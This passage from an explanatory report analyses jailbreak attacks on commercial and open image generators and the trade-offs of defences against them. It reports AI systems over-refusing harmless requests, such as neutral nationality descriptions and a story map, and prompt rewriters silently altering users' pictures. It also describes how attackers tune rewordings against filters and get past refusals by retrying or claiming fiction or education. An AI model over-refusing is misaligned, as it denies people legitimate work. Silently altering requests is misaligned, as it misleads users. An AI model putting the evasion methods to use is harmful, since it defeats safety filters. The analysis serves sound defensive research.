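All the systems with detailed published results have since changed or gained a successor.

| System | Test | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-1 in ChatGPT | *PC^2* | OpenAI has released Images 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 |
| DALL·E 3 | RISE and most earlier attacks | OpenAI planned to switch it off in May 2026 |
| GPT-Image-2 | RISE | Images 2.5 followed in September 2026 |
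| Nano Banana 2 | RISE | Google has released Nano Banana 2.1 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 | Mindgard | OpenAI added safeguards in response |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | White Circle's retest | Images 2.6 followed in November 2026 |

*GPT Image 2 от OpenAI против Nano Banana 2 от Google* (takoekino.pro, 2026), a Russian-language article, gives 12 May as the day OpenAI would retire DALL·E 3. If OpenAI kept to that date, the model had been gone for about four months when the RISE paper appeared. News reports still led with the 13% success rate, which applied only to DALL·E 3. For the OpenAI model that was current at the time, the paper reported 3.3% for nudity and 31.0% for hateful content.

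Kharlapenko and colleagues had a good reason to include DALL·E 3, since most earlier attacks had published results on it. The older model is still useful for comparing attacks, but results on it are weak evidence of whether an attack would work on a current service, because each new model brings a different generator and possibly different filters. The retests show that a newer model can be easier to attack than its predecessor, so an old success rate is not necessarily an upper limit.

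A model's name also doesn't fully identify what a study tested, because the company can update the filters on its servers without changing the name. Kharlapenko and colleagues observe that services often block prompts that used to work, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's safeguards within weeks of Mindgard's report. Anyone can repeat an experiment on an open generator years later by downloading the same version, but outsiders can't do this with a retired commercial one. Researchers may therefore never learn why one team got forbidden pictures from DALL·E 3 with 13% of its prompts and another reported more than 50%.

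## Can defenders make the trade-off harsher, and what does that cost ordinary users?

In the worked example, rewording E passed the text filter with almost no loss of fidelity. Defenders can make the trade-off harsher by catching rewordings like E, checking the generated picture, or changing what the generator draws. The hardest test for any of these defences is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and tunes prompts against it. Researchers sometimes test with adversarial prompts written for older filters instead, but a defence that stops those may still fail once attackers adjust to it.

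### Filters that use the generator's encoding

The filter-generator discrepancy makes rewordings like E possible. A defender can narrow it by having the filter work from the generator's own vectors. Let *v*(*p*) be the vectors that the text encoder produces from a prompt *p*. If the filter's verdict and the picture both depend on the prompt only through *v*(*p*), two prompts with identical vectors always get the same verdict. An attacker can then no longer get past the filter by rewording a refused prompt so that it produces the same vectors. The attacker has to change the vectors, but the picture may still come out much the same, because different vectors can lead to similar pictures.

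Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built a filter of this kind for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their system, Disciplined Diffusion, passes the output of the generator's CLIP text encoder through a small neural network trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then finds the 11 most similar stored harmful prompts and the 11 most similar harmless ones. A second small network turns the two sets of similarities into a safety score between 0 and 1. To pass, a prompt has to resemble harmless prompts as a group, which is harder than avoiding a close match with one forbidden phrase.

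If a prompt fails, the system doesn't refuse it. It generates the picture, divides it into a grid and adds noise to one patch at a time. For the patch in row *i* and column *j*, it calculates

Δᵢⱼ = max{0, S(*x*, *r*) − S(*x*ᵢⱼ, *r*)},

where *x* is the original picture, *x*ᵢⱼ is the picture with that patch disturbed, *r* is a weighted average of the stored harmful examples closest to the prompt, and S is a similarity score based on CLIP. A high value means that the patch contributed to the picture's resemblance to forbidden content. The system blurs the patches with high values and returns the rest unchanged. An attacker who wanted a brown dog on a red sofa would get the sofa with a blurred patch on it.

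Every prompt therefore passes, and the attacker's only obstacle is lost fidelity. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this also deprives attackers of the refusals they use to find the filter's boundary. However, the attacker still receives a picture and can see the blur, or compute a CLIP score as OptJail does. MIND already treats a harmless picture as a distinct kind of failure to learn from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested only fixed sets of prompts, so nobody yet knows how well the defence would work against an attack tuned to it.

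### Results for Disciplined Diffusion

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used the detector NudeNet to count exposed body parts in pictures with and without each defence. The table gives the percentage reduction for SneakyPrompt and I2P prompts. The last column gives the CLIP score for harmless COCO captions as an unscaled cosine similarity.

| Defence | Reduction, SneakyPrompt | Reduction, I2P | CLIP score, harmless captions |
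|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.2456 |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 71.2% | 74.7% | Not given |
| ESD, a concept-erasure method | 84.2% | 63.9% | 0.2397 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 81.8% | 82.6% | 0.2303 |
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 92.7% | 0.2433 |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 99.5% | 96.7% | 0.2445 |

Disciplined Diffusion removed the most nudity and barely changed the CLIP score between prompt and picture for harmless captions. For SneakyPrompt's prompts, that score fell from 0.218 to 0.152, so attackers lost far more fidelity than ordinary users did.

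Both measures overstate the defence's success, though. The system chooses which patches to blur by their effect on CLIP similarity, so a lower CLIP score is partly built in. OptJail's evaluation has the same circularity, but it favours the attack. White Circle also found that NudeNet misses many explicit pictures. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's image filter instead, it still classed the pictures from 14% to 20% of adversarial prompts as harmful at the system's default setting.

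Some of the published figures also conflict. In a test of the system's components, the complete version removed 92.8% of the nudity from SneakyPrompt's pictures. The paper doesn't explain why this is lower than 99.5%. A version that only blocked flagged prompts removed 74.5%, yet the filter flagged about 99% of SneakyPrompt's prompts, so blocking them should have removed nearly all the nudity. The paper's example pictures also show people whom the defence has apparently clothed, which a blur can't do. The defence probably reduces nudity substantially, but the exact size of the reduction is doubtful.

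Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give no false-positive rate. The small change in the score for COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes such as streets and kitchens, suggests that the system rarely spoils images of this kind. It doesn't show what happens to a request for an anatomical drawing or a classical nude.

### Training filters on adversarial prompts

A defender can also collect adversarial prompts, label them as forbidden, and add them to the filter's training examples. If E is among them, its risk score rises, and the attacker has to find another rewording or fall back on C or D. OpenAI says it has retrained its safety classifier to address feedback it has collected.

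This protection depends on how well the filter generalises. Li and colleagues found that prompts built against one type of filter worked poorly against another, so different filters have different gaps. Training on one attack's prompts may close the gaps that attack used and leave others open.

Retraining also raises the scores of harmless prompts that resemble the adversarial ones. If the dog-banning service trains its filter to flag descriptions of floppy ears, it will refuse some requests for toy rabbits. The strictest classifier in the OptJail comparison shows how bad this can get, however it was trained. It let through only 31.0% of that attack's prompts, but also only 31.1% of the harmless literary or indirect descriptions that Chen and colleagues tried. On these two sets of prompts, it flagged indirect language in general and did not distinguish attacks from harmless writing. An attacker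 who tuned prompts on this classifier instead of ShieldLM would probably get more of them through.

### Checking the finished picture

An image filter makes the trade-off harsher because a more faithful picture gives it more to detect. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 shows how much checking the image adds to checking the prompt. The company ran prompts written to produce forbidden pictures and had an automatic grader identify the violations. It then measured how many violations each check would have caught, both in the standard "instant" mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before drawing.

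| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The image check was stronger than the prompt check in both modes, but the prompt check caught some pictures that the image check missed. If their errors were independent, both checks would have missed about 20 pictures in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers, 27 and 58, are only slightly higher. These results support Wen and colleagues' assumption of independence better than their own paper does, at least for prompts that nobody had tuned against the checks.

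An adaptive attacker would look for cases that both checks miss. In instant mode, the 27 missed pictures were 0.9% of the test pictures. On the same generator, RISE succeeded with 3.3% of prompts for nudity and an estimated 31.0% for hateful content. These rates aren't directly comparable, because RISE had three pictures per prompt and the filters may have differed, but they suggest that results on a fixed test set can understate what a determined attacker can achieve.

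The results also depend on the test set. On the newer set that OpenAI used for Images 2.5, Images 2.0 showed users a forbidden picture for 1.64% of prompts. The two versions of Images 2.5 did so for 1.09% and 1.41%, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

### Removing a concept from the generator

Concept erasure tries to make fidelity impossible, so that an attacker gains nothing by getting a prompt past the filter. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the methods into three families. Fine-tuning methods retrain the generator so that it treats the erased concept as a harmless one. To turn dogs into cats, for example, a developer would choose new weights θ that minimise

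‖Φ_θ(*z*, *c*_dog) − Φ₀(*z*, *c*_cat)‖²,

where Φ₀ is the original model's noise prediction, Φ_θ is the altered model's prediction, *z* is the noisy picture, and *c*_dog and *c*_cat are the encodings of the two words. Closed-form methods solve a similar problem for a few of the model's weight matrices in a single calculation, which is much faster. Inference-time methods leave the weights alone and steer the generator away from the concept as it removes the noise.

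The formula controls the model's response to one encoding, *c*_dog. An indirect description of a dog has a different encoding, and the formula doesn't stop the model from producing a dog in response. Developers can add more phrases, but they can't list every phrase that might work.

Erased concepts can return. In tests by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, ESD, a fine-tuning method for erasing concepts, left about 16% of the detected nudity in place for SneakyPrompt's prompts and 36% for I2P's, although Kim and Qi write that ESD ensures that erased concepts "remain irrecoverable". People wrote the I2P prompts, so recovering an erased concept doesn't necessarily take an optimised attack. Erasure can also be incomplete from the start. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cite work on a model trained to forget churches, which stopped drawing steeples but still drew recognisable church buildings.

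*Modal Aphasia* (2025) found a similar weakness in refusal training. The researchers trained models that can both write and draw to refuse requests for pictures of a harmless body part. The models refused most prompts that used the everyday word, but only one ever refused a rare expression for the same thing. Developers face the same difficulty here as with erasure, because they can't test a model on names they haven't thought of.

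Several newer methods in Kim and Qi's survey train the erased model against adversarial prompts. SafeGen instead suppresses forbidden regions through the layers that process the picture, regardless of the prompt. This probably explains why it did much better than ESD in the table. But if a developer publishes the weights, anyone can try to retrain the model on pictures of dogs. Kim and Qi list IMMA, which aims to make such retraining harder.

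Erasure also makes ordinary users' pictures worse. Between the weakest and strongest of the four settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, an inference-time method, nudity removal on SneakyPrompt's prompts rose from 14.1% to 81.8%, while the CLIP score for harmless captions fell from 0.2457 to 0.2303. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this loss of quality to features that forbidden and harmless pictures share. A model that can no longer draw bare skin may also draw worse portraits.

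### Rewriting every prompt

A service can also have a language model rewrite each prompt into a safe version before it reaches the generator. If R(*p*) is the rewritten prompt, the attacker receives M(R(*p*)) instead of M(*p*). If the rewriter removes the dog from every prompt, the attacker gets an image of a sofa instead of a refusal. To succeed, the attacker must find a prompt that still describes a dog after rewriting.

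OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to rewrite forbidden requests as safe ones, and says this is why the share of violating pictures fell from 22.0% to 6.7%. After all the checks, however, the share was almost the same in both modes, at 0.87% in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The checks caught a smaller share of the violations in thinking mode, perhaps because rewriting had already dealt with the obvious ones. The main effect of rewriting was that users got harmless pictures instead of blocked ones.

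That is an improvement for someone who would accept a harmless substitute, but compulsory rewriting also gives the defender a fidelity problem. For a harmless request *u*, the picture should match what the user asked for, so *f*(M(R(*u*)), *u*) should be high. For a forbidden request, it should be low. The rewriter therefore has to distinguish harmless requests from forbidden ones, which the filter was already doing badly.

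Suppose an art student asks for a figure study in the style of a Renaissance nude, and the prompt rewriter adds a robe. A nurse preparing a training leaflet asks for the stages of a pressure sore and gets a patient with a neat bandage. A history teacher asks for a trench after a bombardment and gets soldiers resting in a field. All three pictures are safe, but none is of any use to the person who asked for it. The teacher's case is the most troubling. A refusal would have been obvious, but nobody has told the pupils that the software changed the request, so they may take the picture as accurate.

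Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *OVERT*. They asked a language model to rewrite harmless prompts that image services tended to refuse, keeping the meaning while avoiding a refusal. People then checked the results. For prompts that touched on crime, rewriting cut DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT from 74.0% to 3.0%, but only 44.0% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning. For prompts that touched on sex, 66.2% did.

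Harmless users then face the same choice as attackers, between a refusal and the wrong picture. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting a prompt usually kept its meaning when it added a safe context, such as educational use, and often lost it when it replaced a sensitive word. A service could therefore preserve more of what users meant by adding context and asking them to approve the new prompt, but attackers can claim an educational purpose just as easily.

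### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

When harmful prompts are rare, most of the prompts that a seemingly accurate filter refuses may be harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives a million prompts and 1% of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would then refuse 9,500 harmful prompts and 49,500 harmless ones.

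| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 59,000 blocked prompts, 49,500 are harmless, so 84% of the blocks are mistakes. In general, if a share π of prompts is harmful, the filter catches a share TPR of those and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, the mistaken share of blocks is

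FPR(1 − π) / [FPR(1 − π) + TPR · π].

In this example, the filter would have to flag less than about 0.96% of harmless prompts for fewer than half of its blocks to be mistakes. For the same reason, a service that suspended every customer after one blocked prompt would mostly suspend innocent people, so it has to look for repeated attempts.

The false-positive rate varies across harmless prompts. The 68.9% rate in the OptJail study applies to literary and indirect descriptions, which may be uncommon. But if 2% of the harmless prompts in the example were of this kind, that classifier would block about 13,600 of them, more than the total number of harmful prompts.

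### Measured over-blocking

Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on 1,800 harmless prompts in nine categories, such as privacy, violence and copyright, and on 1,785 harmful counterparts. They counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if the system refused it or produced a picture that at least two of three judge models labeled harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that ended safely |
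|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an image filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues wrote the prompts to sound risky and kept those that another model tended to refuse. They also checked by hand a sample of the prompts labeled "harmless", and in every category more than 92% of them were harmless.

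Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal and describe the trade-off as fundamental. The averages in the table give a correlation of 0.70, which supports a weaker conclusion. DALL·E 3's developer interface did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, so a better filter can evidently reduce both kinds of error. Cheng and colleagues credit DALL·E 3's LLM-based text filter, though they could observe only the system's responses.

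Comparing the two versions of DALL·E 3 comes closer to isolating the effect of stricter policies. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both versions used the same filters, but that ChatGPT applied stricter policies. The harmful prompts ended safely 15 percentage points more often in the ChatGPT version, but it also refused the harmless ones 33 points more often.

Some refusals added no safety and burdened legitimate users, such as game designers, more than attackers. In the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT rejected a video-game scene about smuggling but accepted a realistic depiction of smugglers at work.

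More recent systems differ just as widely. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated pictures, reports that Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-Image-2. For prompts about race, Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0%, and it refused some neutral descriptions of nationalities on all three attempts. These refusals may have had some benefit, because RISE produced hateful pictures less often on Nano Banana 2 than on GPT-Image-2. But they make the system less useful to people who want pictures of particular ethnic and religious groups, including members of those groups.

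GPT-Image-2 also makes such mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive storytelling, reports that the model refused to draw a map for a story about an escape from a mental hospital. The researchers got past some refusals from various models by trying again, and others by adding that the content was fictional. Harmless users therefore have to retry and reword prompts as attackers do, but with less patience and no software to help them.

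Developers publish much less about how often their filters block permissible requests than about how often forbidden pictures get through. OpenAI's 2025 figures for GPT-4o's image generator show that refusals by the chat model more than doubled the share of permissible requests that were wrongly refused. The company's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give detailed rates for forbidden pictures but none for over-blocking, so readers can't tell whether a lower rate of forbidden pictures came from a better filter or just a stricter one.

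### Stricter filters or targeted ones

The best argument for strict filters is that the two kinds of error do very different amounts of harm. A wrongly refused user loses a little time, whereas a sexual image of a child or a convincing intimate fake can do lasting damage. If a stricter setting stops ΔH more harmful requests and blocks ΔB more harmless ones, it is worth adopting when

harm of one forbidden picture / cost of one wrongful refusal > ΔB / ΔH.

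The JailbreakDiffBench results give a realistic estimate of how many harmless prompts a stricter filter blocks, because the harmless prompts came from real users. As a text filter, GPT-4o caught 6.8 percentage points more of the forbidden prompts than GPT-4o-mini did, but flagged 41 points more of the harmless ones. If 1% of a million prompts were harmful, switching to GPT-4o would stop 680 more harmful prompts and block about 406,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 600 harmless prompts for each harmful one. Most people would accept that trade-off to prevent abuse material, but few would accept it to prevent fictional gore.

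This calculation assumes that nobody retries a blocked request. An attacker with an automated search submits another prompt, while the art student may give up, so a strict text filter can harm ordinary users more and stop fewer attackers than you would expect from its catch rate. In White Circle's tests, a stricter cut-off stopped two attacks that had not been retuned, but RISE still had some success when it searched directly against a strict filter.

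A service can apply strict rules only where the harm is severe and harmless requests are few, and rely on context and image checks elsewhere. OpenAI already runs extra evaluations for categories that involve minors and has a separate policy for biological risks. This targeted approach seems the better general policy, because it limits most wrongful refusals to the categories where strict rules prevent the most harm. However, the service must be able to recognise the severe cases, for example by telling whether a face belongs to a real person, and attackers will concentrate on requests near the edge of a strict category.

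Targeted editing is useful mainly when the forbidden content occupies a distinct part of the picture, such as a naked body, which Disciplined Diffusion can blur. In a fake picture of a politician with an extremist flag, neither the face nor the flag is necessarily forbidden. Blurring either one would spoil the fake, but it would also spoil many images for news and history lessons unless the system could tell which scenes were false.
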